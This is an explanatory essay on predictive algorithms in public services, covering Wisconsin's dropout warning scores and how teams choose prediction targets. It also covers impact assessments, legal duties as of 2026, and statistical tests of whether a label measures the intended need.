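Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, including test scores, family income, race and school size, to predict whether the pupil will finish high school on time. It labels about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. The department recommends that schools look at the high-risk pupils first, but schools decide what to do for them.

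Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the graduation forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The scores underestimated almost every pupil's chance of graduating on time, but they ranked pupils in roughly the right order.

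A school that worked up from the lowest scores would reach White pupils before non-White pupils at the same risk. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils scored about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. The scores are miscalibrated on graduation, the actual target, so an ordinary calibration check can find the problem. It is unclear whether this changed who received help.

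To find out whether the labels improved graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just either side of the cut-offs, who had almost the same scores and were much alike but received different labels. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, and that interval also includes zero.

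This is weak evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that the system failed. An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison also covers only pupils close to the cut-offs, so it doesn't measure the effect on those at the highest risk.

Trials of similar systems have been only slightly more encouraging. In a federal trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University with a better result, in which an advising scheme based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. That trial tested the data and the advising together, so the advising may account for most of the gain.

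Predicting an outcome also doesn't show which intervention would help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) compares the problem to diagnosis. A forecast of poor grades helps only if someone then provides tutoring or money, and the same forecast could describe a pupil who is struggling with algebra or one who works nights to help pay the rent.

### Individuals, whole schools or more places

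Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed scores for individual pupils. They trained one model on everything in the files and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. The table describes the 11% of pupils that each model rated most at risk in a test group of about 40,000.

| | All information | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
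| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

If a programme raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it will produce the same number of extra graduates in either group. The school-based model is cheaper and easier to explain. It also suits help that goes to a whole school, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school or district data predict dropout as reliably as individual data. The table shows a small loss of accuracy, but by his argument the loss doesn't matter.

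The argument depends on the gain being the same for everyone, which was clearly untrue of the student aid reminders. If gains differ here, the school-based model could be the better choice, because the pupils it selects are closer to graduating and may respond better. Individual scores could be better if the help is something like intensive tutoring for pupils who are far behind. A clear drawback of the school-based model is that it passes over struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test group were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

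Wisconsin is well suited to helping whole schools because its districts are so segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each, a programme has 100 places, and 44 pupils will drop out without help. If 40 of them attend the first school, giving every place to that school reaches 40 of the 44 without any forecast. If the 44 are split evenly between the schools, the same policy reaches only half of them, and a forecast for each pupil could reach many more.

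Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) turned this into a general model in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. According to the summary in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), they found that choosing individuals beats choosing whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. The budget matters partly because a small one can go entirely to the worst-off schools, where many pupils need help. A larger budget also pays for places in schools where few pupils need help, and there it helps to know which pupils do.

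Better forecasts can also take longer. A school that waits another year will know more about which pupils are likely to drop out, but some will have left by then. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows that when inequality is high or the budget is large, it can be better to help people now, using a less accurate forecast.

An agency could also spend money on more places instead of a better forecast. Suppose a job centre can coach 100 of its 1,000 new clients, and 100 of the 1,000 will still be out of work in a year without coaching. Its current forecast identifies 40 of those 100, and a better one would identify 50. The centre could also reach ten more by keeping the current forecast and coaching the next 40 clients on its list, if a quarter of them would otherwise stay unemployed. If coaching works equally well for all of them, the better forecast is worth buying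 only if it costs less than the 40 extra places.

In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2024) uses several standard statistical models to work out when better prediction helps more than extra places. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) make the same comparison for programmes meant to reach the worst off, using German data on long-term unemployment. They find that better prediction matters most when a forecast explains almost none of the differences between people or almost all of them. Between those extremes, where many real forecasts lie, extra places often help more.

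These comparisons mostly count how many at-risk people a programme reaches. An agency can't use them to decide what to buy unless it knows whether its help works, and the Wisconsin estimates leave that uncertain. The Colorado child protection trial has a similar gap because it did not measure how much good an investigation does.

### Who loses under each ranking

Ranking by gain can give people with equal need unequal chances of help, even when every estimate is correct. A Kenyan household with several working-age adults would probably rank above an equally poor one headed by an elderly widow. Haushofer and colleagues warn that ranking by gain may deepen existing inequalities, because households headed by widows appeared to gain less. Some people gain little from a grant because they can't get a loan or reach a market, which may also be why they are poor. They may need larger grants, help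 over a longer period or something other than cash.

Ranking by risk can fail the same people in a less visible way. If the nurse visits Ana, the programme's records will show that it reached the patient in greatest need, but Ana will probably go to hospital anyway, and so may Chloe. If one group has many patients like Ana, an audit could find that the group gets its full share of visits while its health hardly improves. Inoue (2025) argues in *The High-benefit Approach* that estimating gains could reduce health disparities by identifying such patients so that doctors can offer them something else, though this depends on doctors having an alternative to offer.

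The people who gain most are not always the better off. Inoue describes a reanalysis of an Oregon experiment on the effects of Medicaid coverage. The people whose blood pressure improved most had previously spent little or nothing on health care. An algorithm that predicted costs would have ranked them near the bottom, even though they would rank near the top by gain.

We can use data to measure how far the two rankings differ, but not to decide which to follow. One way to combine them is to multiply each person's gain by a weight that rises with need. Chloe would gain 25 points and Ana 2, so Ana should get the visit only if a point for her counts more than 12.5 times as much as a point for Chloe, which few people would accept. If Ana would gain 15 points, a point for her would need to count only about 1.7 times as much, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it should.

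Haushofer and colleagues carried out this kind of calculation for Kenya with a standard formula for the value of an outcome y, such as consumption per person:

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

When α is close to zero, an extra dollar counts about the same for everyone. As α rises, a dollar for a poor household counts for more. Each value of α corresponds to the sure payment that someone would accept in place of an even chance of $0 or $100, which is $50 when α is zero. When the outcome is consumption, a planner would prefer the poorest half of households to the half that gained most only if α were high enough to bring the sure payment below about $36. Even at $33, the strongest preference for helping poorer households that was considered, between 41% and 64% of the planner's ideal choices were outside the poorest half, depending on the outcome.

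In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing households only by poverty is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". Calling those preferences extreme is a value judgement. Their 2022 paper compares the threshold with a laboratory estimate from Nairobi, equivalent to a sure payment of about $49, but that estimate describes how people gamble with their own money, and someone who takes risks for herself may still think a charity should help the poorest first.

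Training an algorithm on risk alone gives no weight to whether the help works, while training it on gain alone counts every point of gain equally, however badly off the person is. More data would improve either forecast, but the organisation would still have to decide how much more a point of gain should count for Ana than for Chloe.

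## How teams choose targets, and assessments meant to improve the choice

Teams usually choose a target while trying to get a project to work with whatever data they have, and they may change it several times. They rarely weigh one person's need against another's gain when they make the choice.

### How a good sales lead became a credit score

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such project at a company they call CarCorp. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at CarCorp's parent company and conducted more than 50 interviews with staff. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

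CarCorp's data had no column for lead quality, and its staff disagreed about how to define it. Some looked at a person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined one as a person whom that particular dealer would finance. The data scientists planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. Then they found that few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.

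The company did have rough credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team tried to predict the scores of the rest. The known scores came as ranges, which differed by supplier. According to industry wisdom, dealers were much more likely to approve people with scores above 500, so two categories seemed to be enough. But many people were in the range from 476 to 525, and the models sorted them little better than chance. Free tax data didn't help. The team couldn't tell whether commercial credit data would help without buying it, and decided not to buy it. Two months later the company halted the project.

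Each change of target was a sensible response to missing data, but the last target would have treated people differently from the first. The matching plan might still have sent a woman with a score of 480 to a dealer who had lent to people like her, whereas the cut-off would have ruled her out. Passi and Barocas add that the cut-off might have been fairer in one respect, because matching would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version.

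This was a single project that never launched, so it can't show how often targets drift this way, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

### What competes with validity

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, for about an hour each. The interviewees described a past project and then worked through an invented one, such as choosing a target for a model meant to find patients with high "medical acuity". "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

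The interviewees wanted a target that captured the concept they cared about, that a model could predict accurately, that colleagues could understand, that cost little to collect and that would be available wherever the model ran. Their five criteria did not include equity between groups.

The interviewees were often stricter about accuracy than about validity. One used a fixed AUC threshold of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) Validity has no such number, and the interviewees tolerated flaws in it when the target was convenient or the stakes seemed low.

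This combination favours outcomes that are easy to predict. Suppose a team can predict which patients will have high costs with an AUC of 0.8, and which will have untreated pain with an AUC of 0.65. The team would keep costs as its target and drop pain, even if a mediocre prediction of pain would direct help better than a good prediction of costs.

Guerdan and colleagues describe five ways in which data scientists arrive at a target or repair one.

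| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Copies a target from earlier projects | Predicting whether university applicants will get a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Measuring "work ethic" as the gap between students' school grades and the grades their test scores would predict |
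| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney problems instead of heart problems as the complications of diabetes |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap outcome and checks it against a better but scarce one | Using performance in an early online lesson to stand in for reading tests |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition of an outcome | Revising the definition of an animal disease 20 to 30 times with vets |

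The swap in the table from heart problems to kidney problems happened because heart problems were hard to predict from the available blood measures. Kidney problems were easier to predict, partly because their definition was closely related to those same measures. The data scientist accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, and said it would matter more in a clinic. There, the swap would shift attention from patients heading for a heart attack to patients with failing kidneys.

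Composing a target from several measures can bring it closer to the concept, but colleagues may not accept the result. One interviewee built a combined measure of student engagement. Engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, so the interviewee went back to a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as "hard data".

Some evidence supported the work-ethic measure. Students with low scores were more willing to copy homework and less likely to stay and graduate. But a student who needs a night job will also get lower grades than her test scores predict, and is also more likely to leave. A university that used the score to identify lazy students would sometimes mistake poor students for lazy ones.

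Data scientists catch some serious flaws. One data scientist's model for coeliac disease predicted test results well, but it was meant for everyone who came to a general clinic, and doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. This selective-labels problem did not show up in the accuracy figures. The data scientist found it by thinking about how the records were created, and abandoned the project when the team could not work around it.

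Other checks were quicker. One interviewee compared the number of recorded cases of a disease with its known prevalence, and another asked former teachers to explain why an essay had received its grade. Comparing totals can expose a badly wrong label but will miss one that overcounts in one group and undercounts in another.

Guerdan and colleagues recruited interviewees from their own professional networks, and most of the evidence is what people remembered about their own work. The evidence shows the kinds of compromise that happen but not how common each one is.

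### Impact assessments and workshops

Several methods are meant to make teams think about their choice of target before it harms anyone. An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a structured review of what a system is for and whom it could hurt. Canada requires federal departments to complete one before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Officials answer about 100 online questions about the project, the decision, the data and the people affected. Most answers add risk points, and others add points for precautions such as consultation and testing for bias. The total determines which of four levels the system is assigned. A person must make the final decision at the top two levels. Departments must publish the results at every level.

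A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions has its system's risk score cut by 15%. That would move a system with 55% of the possible risk points from level three to level two. A department can therefore lower a system's level by following good procedures, even if the system's target is wrong.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a health care version in 2022 for developers who wanted access to a planned national collection of medical images. It has seven steps:

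1. The developers write down the system's purpose and imagine how it could go well or badly.
2. The data's custodians screen the application.
3. Patients and members of the public discuss the project with the developers in a workshop.
4. The developers revise their assessment.
5. A committee decides whether they get the data.
6. The custodians publish the assessment.
7. The developers update it as the project changes.

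At the fifth step, the committee can stop the project by withholding the data, so this version constrains a team more than a self-assessment questionnaire does.

Workshops can also start earlier, with the problem instead of a proposed system. In 2020, Martin and colleagues suggested adapting community-based system dynamics. A facilitator asks people what is going wrong, writes down the things that matter to them and draws arrows from causes to effects. The group then looks for loops. For example, if a clinic books two patients into one slot, long waits may discourage people from coming back, so they miss more appointments and the clinic double-books them more often. Participants who find such a loop have a reason to question the plan before anyone has trained a model.

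### A failure-mode analysis of missed appointments

*Failure mode and effects analysis* comes from engineering, and hospitals also use it to make procedures safer. A team lists the steps of a process and asks of each one what could go wrong, why, and with what result. It then rates every possible failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the ratings:

priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of noticing

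The team starts with the highest numbers, makes changes and rates the process again.

Suppose a clinic loses a fifth of its appointments because patients don't turn up. It plans to predict who will miss an appointment and double-book the slots of those with high scores. A developer, a receptionist, a nurse and two patients review the plan together. The table shows some of what they might find, with invented ratings.

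| What could go wrong | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff record a patient who couldn't get there as a no-show | 6 | 7 | 8 | 336 |
| Staff record a patient who tried to cancel, but couldn't get through by telephone, as a no-show | 5 | 5 | 9 | 225 |
| Both patients turn up for the same slot | 6 | 7 | 3 | 126 |
| A patient leaves after a long wait and a serious illness goes untreated | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

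The first two rows concern the label. The receptionist knows that the booking system uses the same code for every missed appointment, and the patients know that the telephone line is engaged all morning. A developer working alone from the data file would have little reason to suspect either.

In that discussion, the clinic would also have to decide what the score is for. To double-book efficiently, it needs to know only whether a slot will be empty, and its records of missed appointments capture that well. The unfairness comes from how the clinic uses the forecast. For example, suppose two patients always mean to come. One drives and misses 5% of her appointments. The other depends on two buses and misses 25%, so the clinic double-books her. If the extra patients turn up 80% of the time, two people will compete for one slot at 60% of her appointments (0.75 × 0.8). She bears this burden because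 of the buses, though she is as willing to come as the patient who drives.

If the clinic offered lifts instead, it would need to predict who would come with a lift but not without one. Its records don't show this gain in attendance. The clinic could start by adding separate codes for patients who forgot, couldn't travel or tried to cancel, and by calling a sample of those who missed an appointment. If these steps cut the first failure's score for difficulty of detection from 8 to 3, its priority score would fall from 336 to 126.

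The last row shows a weakness of the formula, which ranks an untreated illness below a busy telephone line because untreated illness is rare. Teams that use the method often deal with every very severe failure first, regardless of the product the formula gives.

### Do these methods work?

The ratings also look more exact than they are. Shebl and colleagues (2009) asked two teams at a British hospital to analyse the same process, the use of two antibiotics. Fewer than a fifth of the failures they identified appeared on both teams' lists. One team's table is therefore a useful set of warnings, but it is probably incomplete and depends heavily on who is on the team.

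There is better evidence that people without technical training can contribute. Kuo and colleagues (2023) used comic strips to explain a housing score to homeless people and frontline workers in an American county, and the participants gave specific criticism of the system's design. But organizations that consult people don't have to act on what they hear. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare pilot despite objections from the benefit recipients it had consulted.

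Another approach is to give reviewers a list of questions. Adebamowo and colleagues offer ten for people who review health research, based on four areas they think a review should cover. They checked the four areas against published failures, such as the use of cost as a proxy for need, and found that each failure fitted at least one area. This is a weak test because the problems in those cases were already known.

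None of these results shows that an assessment leads teams to choose better targets. A convincing study would give similar teams the same project, with a flaw hidden in the label, and ask only some of them to do an assessment. The researchers would count how many teams found the flaw, how many changed the target and how many rejected a sound target by mistake. Teams also can't measure the size of a problem by discussing it. The clinic's team could suspect that missed buses distort its records, but it would need statistical checks to find out by how much.

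### Starting too late

Critics usually object that such assessments begin after someone has fixed the objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that such an audit may certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation". They call this risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes a compliance check and is then presented to the public with an auditor's authority.

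Narayanan (2025) observes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors test whether their products predict job performance. Journalists testing one product that scores video interviews found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a product could pass a bias audit comparing men and women and still be useless for choosing staff.

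Some assessments do start with the system's purpose. Organisations that follow the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology document what a system is for, consult outsiders and decide whether to go ahead. UNESCO's assessment covers whether using AI is justified. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept this but consider the existing frameworks too fragmented. They want every audit of an important system to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, which proxies they used and why those proxies represent the goal.

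Adebamowo and colleagues would also ask whether the concept is the right one to pursue, even if the label measures it well. To keep the work manageable, they would reserve full reviews for studies that make certain claims, such as those about subgroups, equity or use in clinics.

Moving the assessment to the start would not be enough, however, because the target can change. At CarCorp, an assessment in the first month would have examined dealers' approvals, a target the team soon dropped, and somebody would have had to repeat it when the team turned to credit scores. A practical rule would be to record every change of target, with the reason, and to reopen the assessment each time. Guerdan and colleagues likewise want tools that support the improvised way data scientists work instead of replacing it with a plan made in advance. They knew of only two software systems designed to help construct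 a target, compared with many for testing a model after its target has been chosen.

Narayanan puts more weight on what happens after launch, particularly on explanations and appeals. These protect people in individual cases, but he says they have proved much harder to secure. In the Netherlands, a system that wrongly accused families of welfare fraud, and gave them no way to appeal, led to a scandal that brought down the government. Appeals are most useful when an algorithm imposes a burden, because people accused of fraud know about the accusation. A patient left off a nurse's list because of a low score may never learn that there was a decision to appeal, so programmes that offer help depend more on choosing the right target beforehand.

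### Should some predictions be refused?

A team that follows all this advice still assumes that it should predict something. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, question that assumption. Barocas and Narayanan are the other two authors. By *predictive optimization* they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person on the strength of the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important applications and tested seven objections against each:

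- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Nobody can predict many social outcomes accurately.
- Technical adjustments can't fix unequal performance between groups.
- Proper appeals would use up much of the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system.

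Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases, and they conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". They want developers to have to show that a system does no harm, instead of civil society groups having to show that it does, as they do now. They would stop developers who can't show this. The amount of justification needed would vary with the application.

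Their main illustration is an imaginary American state that replaces the minimum driving age with a forecast of each applicant's accidents. Accidents are rare, so the developers predict speeding violations instead. Neighbourhood and wealth are strong predictors, so the scheme disadvantages poorer applicants, and some families move house to get a better score. A teenager who fails the assessment can appeal, but she can't argue her case because she doesn't know what counted against her.

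According to Wang and colleagues, Johnson and Zhang argue for prediction by pointing to the faults of the bureaucratic rules it would replace. Welfare programmes often have vague goals, nobody tests whether their criteria meet those goals, and interest groups can get their favoured categories added. A simple poverty line also treats a family just below it differently from one just above. Human judgement, the other common alternative, is inconsistent and can be biased. A forecast at least has a stated target that outsiders can criticise.

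Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test their rules if they chose to, and that simple scoring formulas, which staff can work out by hand, are often about as accurate as machine learning. They also dispute how often the umbrella argument of Kleinberg and colleagues applies. They found no problem in which a forecast alone was enough to identify the best intervention. They count the hip and knee operations among the doubtful cases.

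Several of the seven objections also apply to the alternatives. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, is a proxy for maturity, and it keeps careful 15-year-olds off the road. Its advantages are that everyone understands it and can plan around it. In the Colorado child protection trial, children came to somewhat less harm when staff could see forecasts of removal, which suggests that a score can be useful even if its target is flawed.

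That trial meets the demand for proof because it tested the tool against an outcome that child protection staff did not control. Developers can meet this standard, but not by reporting accuracy on their own label. The proposal's weakness is that it requires a trial for a new forecast and nothing for existing practice, so an agency can keep an unfair rule for years simply because it is already there. It would be fairer to ask for evidence about both.

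### Legal duties in late 2026

The law does not go as far as that presumption. The European Union's AI Act will require certain organisations to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They will have to describe how they will use the system, who could be affected, what the risks are and how people can complain. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act only encourages these organisations to involve affected people, "where appropriate".

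No organisation has to do this yet. The duty was to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include decisions on public benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

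The Act does not require the rights assessment to justify the choice of label. Its data governance rules come closer, because developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. If regulators enforce this strictly, a developer who uses costs as a proxy for need would have to defend that assumption. This duty also starts in December 2027 for the listed uses.

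The main American rule for health care, already in force, implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The federal health department, HHS, has not prescribed particular steps. The American College of Radiology gave the compliance deadline as 1 May 2025, but warned that changes at HHS had made its enforcement plans less clear.

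The duty to look for problems therefore depends on a tool's inputs, not its target. A hospital would have had to examine the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, but only because its inputs included age and sex, and the hospital might then have checked for age or sex discrimination instead of racial discrimination. The general ban would still apply to the algorithm's effects on Black patients. The rule probably would not cover the invented clinic's model at all, since McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the definition excludes scheduling tools unrelated to clinical decisions.

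A federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only where they treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. In June 2026, HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on race, national origin, age and disability, and against other forms of sex discrimination.

The rule's practical effect has become less certain because of a change under a different civil rights law. In July, HHS (2026) ended liability for *disparate impact*, meaning unintended discriminatory effects, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The announcement does not mention section 1557, which the Milbank Memorial Fund describes as another law built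 on the disparate-impact model. If HHS also began to require proof of intent under section 1557, a hospital could defend a biased label by showing that it chose to predict costs because the data were easy to get.

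## Statistical tests of a target before launch

A team that suspects a flaw in its label can use records of past cases to estimate how much the flaw matters. The simplest checks need only a list and a chart, while the most demanding need several measures of the same thing or assumptions about unrecorded outcomes.

### A list and a chart

In their 2021 playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues start with an inventory of every algorithm an organisation uses. For each one, the team writes down the ideal target, the actual target and the risk that the difference between them will hurt an underserved group. The actual target can be hard to find. In the playbook's example, a manager describes a product as a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention, and the team has to read the vendor's promotional material to learn that it predicts a year's medical costs.

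The team then sorts past cases by score into ten or a hundred bins and plots the average outcome in each bin, with a separate line for each group. The first plot uses the algorithm's actual target as the outcome. If the lines coincide, the score is calibrated across groups on that target. The team then repeats the plot with each available measure that is closer to the ideal target. If the lines now separate, members of one group have to be in greater need than members of another to get the same score. If the chart is hard to read, the team can test the difference between groups at the programme's cut-off, for example among the top 2% of scores.

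One hospital used this approach to check how it sorted emergency patients. Nearly every American emergency department uses the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of the resources a patient will use. Equally urgent patients use different amounts of resources depending on their race and insurance. The hospital's data had no column for "critically ill", so doctors and experienced nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and data scientists translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. By that measure, the index was much better at detecting critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

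Obermeyer and colleagues warn that no basic check will reveal that an algorithm has the wrong target, because someone must first specify the right one. The chart can also mislead if the measure chosen for it is poor. A count of clinic visits, for example, would miss many of the same patients that costs miss.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to judge measures of constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies social scientists' methods to algorithms and divides construct validity into seven parts. The table illustrates them with "value-added" models, which many American school districts use to estimate teachers' effectiveness from changes in their pupils' test scores. The discriminant, predictive and consequential examples are hypothetical.

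| Part | Question | Teacher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A respected teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The models treat gains in test scores as the whole of good teaching |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | One teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
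| Discriminant | Does it capture some other construct instead? | Scores might mostly follow the income of pupils' families |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of the measure? | Pupils of high-scoring teachers should be more likely to finish school |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | Scores that swing so widely are unlikely to support most ideas about good teaching |
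| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers might avoid classes with many struggling pupils |

Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for, so a team can't just tick off its seven parts. For example, agreement between measures can be misleading. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, would probably agree with other scores that treat arrests as crimes, but all of them would share that flaw.

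Discriminant validity is also hard to judge, because two constructs may be related in reality. Jacobs and Wallach see a warning sign in the low share of Black patients among those the cost algorithm selected, although that share was higher than in the hospital's sample. A team needs a standard for how closely a score may correlate with race.

### Testing for a forbidden outcome

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes such a standard. The developer names one or more permitted outcomes, each a reasonable stand-in for the ideal target, and a forbidden outcome that the algorithm should not predict. The forbidden outcome could be race or gender or, for a tool meant to diagnose depression, chronic pain, which often accompanies depression but needs different treatment.

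The algorithm passes if it predicts every permitted outcome better than the forbidden one. With L for the loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse, the condition is

E[L(forbidden)] > E[L(permitted)] for every permitted outcome

The test has four steps:

1. Use some of the past cases to convert the algorithm's score into a probability of each outcome separately.
2. Calculate the loss on each outcome for a fresh set of cases.
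3. Rank the outcomes for each person, from best predicted to worst.
4. Check whether the forbidden outcome ranks worse, on average, than it would if the outcomes were interchangeable.

If only one outcome is permitted, the developer compares the two losses directly. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as a permitted one, and the algorithm passes only if the data provide strong evidence against that hypothesis.

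The conversion in the first step (a form of calibration) can change the test's result. Coston trained a model to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year, using their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model failed the test for race, but it would have passed without the conversion, because its predictions are often near 50%, which is a very poor forecast of whether a student is White when 93% of the students are. The conversion lets the test measure how much the score reveals about race.

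The table shows how well the model's score separated students on each outcome, using the AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Outcome | Status | AUC | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above-median first-year grades | Permitted | 0.63 | |
| Above-median final grades | Permitted | 0.65 | |
| Passing the bar exam | Permitted | 0.76 | |
| Race | Forbidden | 0.89 | Failed |
| Gender | Forbidden | 0.50 | Passed |
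| Top family income category | Forbidden | 0.54 | Failed |

Of the four outcomes tested, race was predicted best for 91% of students. Coston also trained a version of the model to keep a second model from predicting race, but that version failed too.

The result for family income exposes a weakness in the test. The score reveals almost nothing about income, yet the model failed because only about 8% of students are in the top category, and rare outcomes are easy to predict with a low loss. If a fraction p of people have an outcome, someone who knows nothing else and gives everybody the probability p has an average log loss, one of the two penalties Coston suggests, of

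−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The loss from guessing the average is 0.69 for an outcome that half of people have, 0.28 for one that 8% have and 0.25 for one that 93% have. Random scores would therefore have a lower loss for race than for above-median grades, and would fail the test. Coston intends the conversion to remove differences caused by how common each outcome is, but it removes only some of them. One fix would be to compare how far each loss falls below the loss from guessing the average.

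The AUC is better evidence that the law school score follows race, though the dataset had lost some records, particularly those of non-White applicants. When Coston trained the model to predict bar passage instead of grades, the score still followed race, with an AUC of 0.90. The link with race therefore seems to come mainly from the test scores and grades the model uses as inputs, and the AUC test can't distinguish this from a link caused by a bad label.

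Coston also tested COMPAS on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permitted outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being Black. The AUCs were similar, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. COMPAS failed both tests, though the p-value for race missed the required 0.025 by only 0.0005. The failure on age may partly reflect the weakness just described, because under-25s are a minority of defendants.

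Coston calls a failed test inconclusive because the algorithm may be tracking the forbidden outcome, or there may be too few cases to show that it isn't. She recommends collecting more data first. If the algorithm still fails, the team should reconsider its choice of target instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

Passing such a test is weak evidence against label choice bias. An algorithm may predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor record of crime. The cost algorithm gave Black and White patients similar scores on average, so a test of whether its scores predicted race would probably have found little relationship, even though the algorithm was biased.

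### Comparing several plausible targets

If a team can defend more than one target, it can calculate how much the choice matters. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, did this with the artificial version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had published. They used the same three targets as the original audit, but instead of choosing one, they put the three forecasts on a common scale and averaged them:

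score = w₁ × total costs + w₂ × avoidable costs + w₃ × chronic conditions

The weights add up to 1. Allegheny County's housing assessment also adds up several forecasts.

A small change in the weights can decide who gets a place. Suppose one patient's forecasts are 1.5 for total costs and 0.5 for conditions, and another's are 0.6 and 1.3. With equal weights on these two targets, the first patient ranks higher, scoring 1.0 against 0.95. With 40% on costs and 60% on conditions, the second ranks higher, scoring 1.02 against 0.9.

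In the hospital data, the choice of weights could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients. Keeping one target and switching between models of almost equal accuracy affected only 1% to 2%.

When the programme took the top 10%, more than half of the places went to patients who qualified under every combination of weights. Those places are easier to defend, and the team can concentrate on the patients whose selection depends on the weights.

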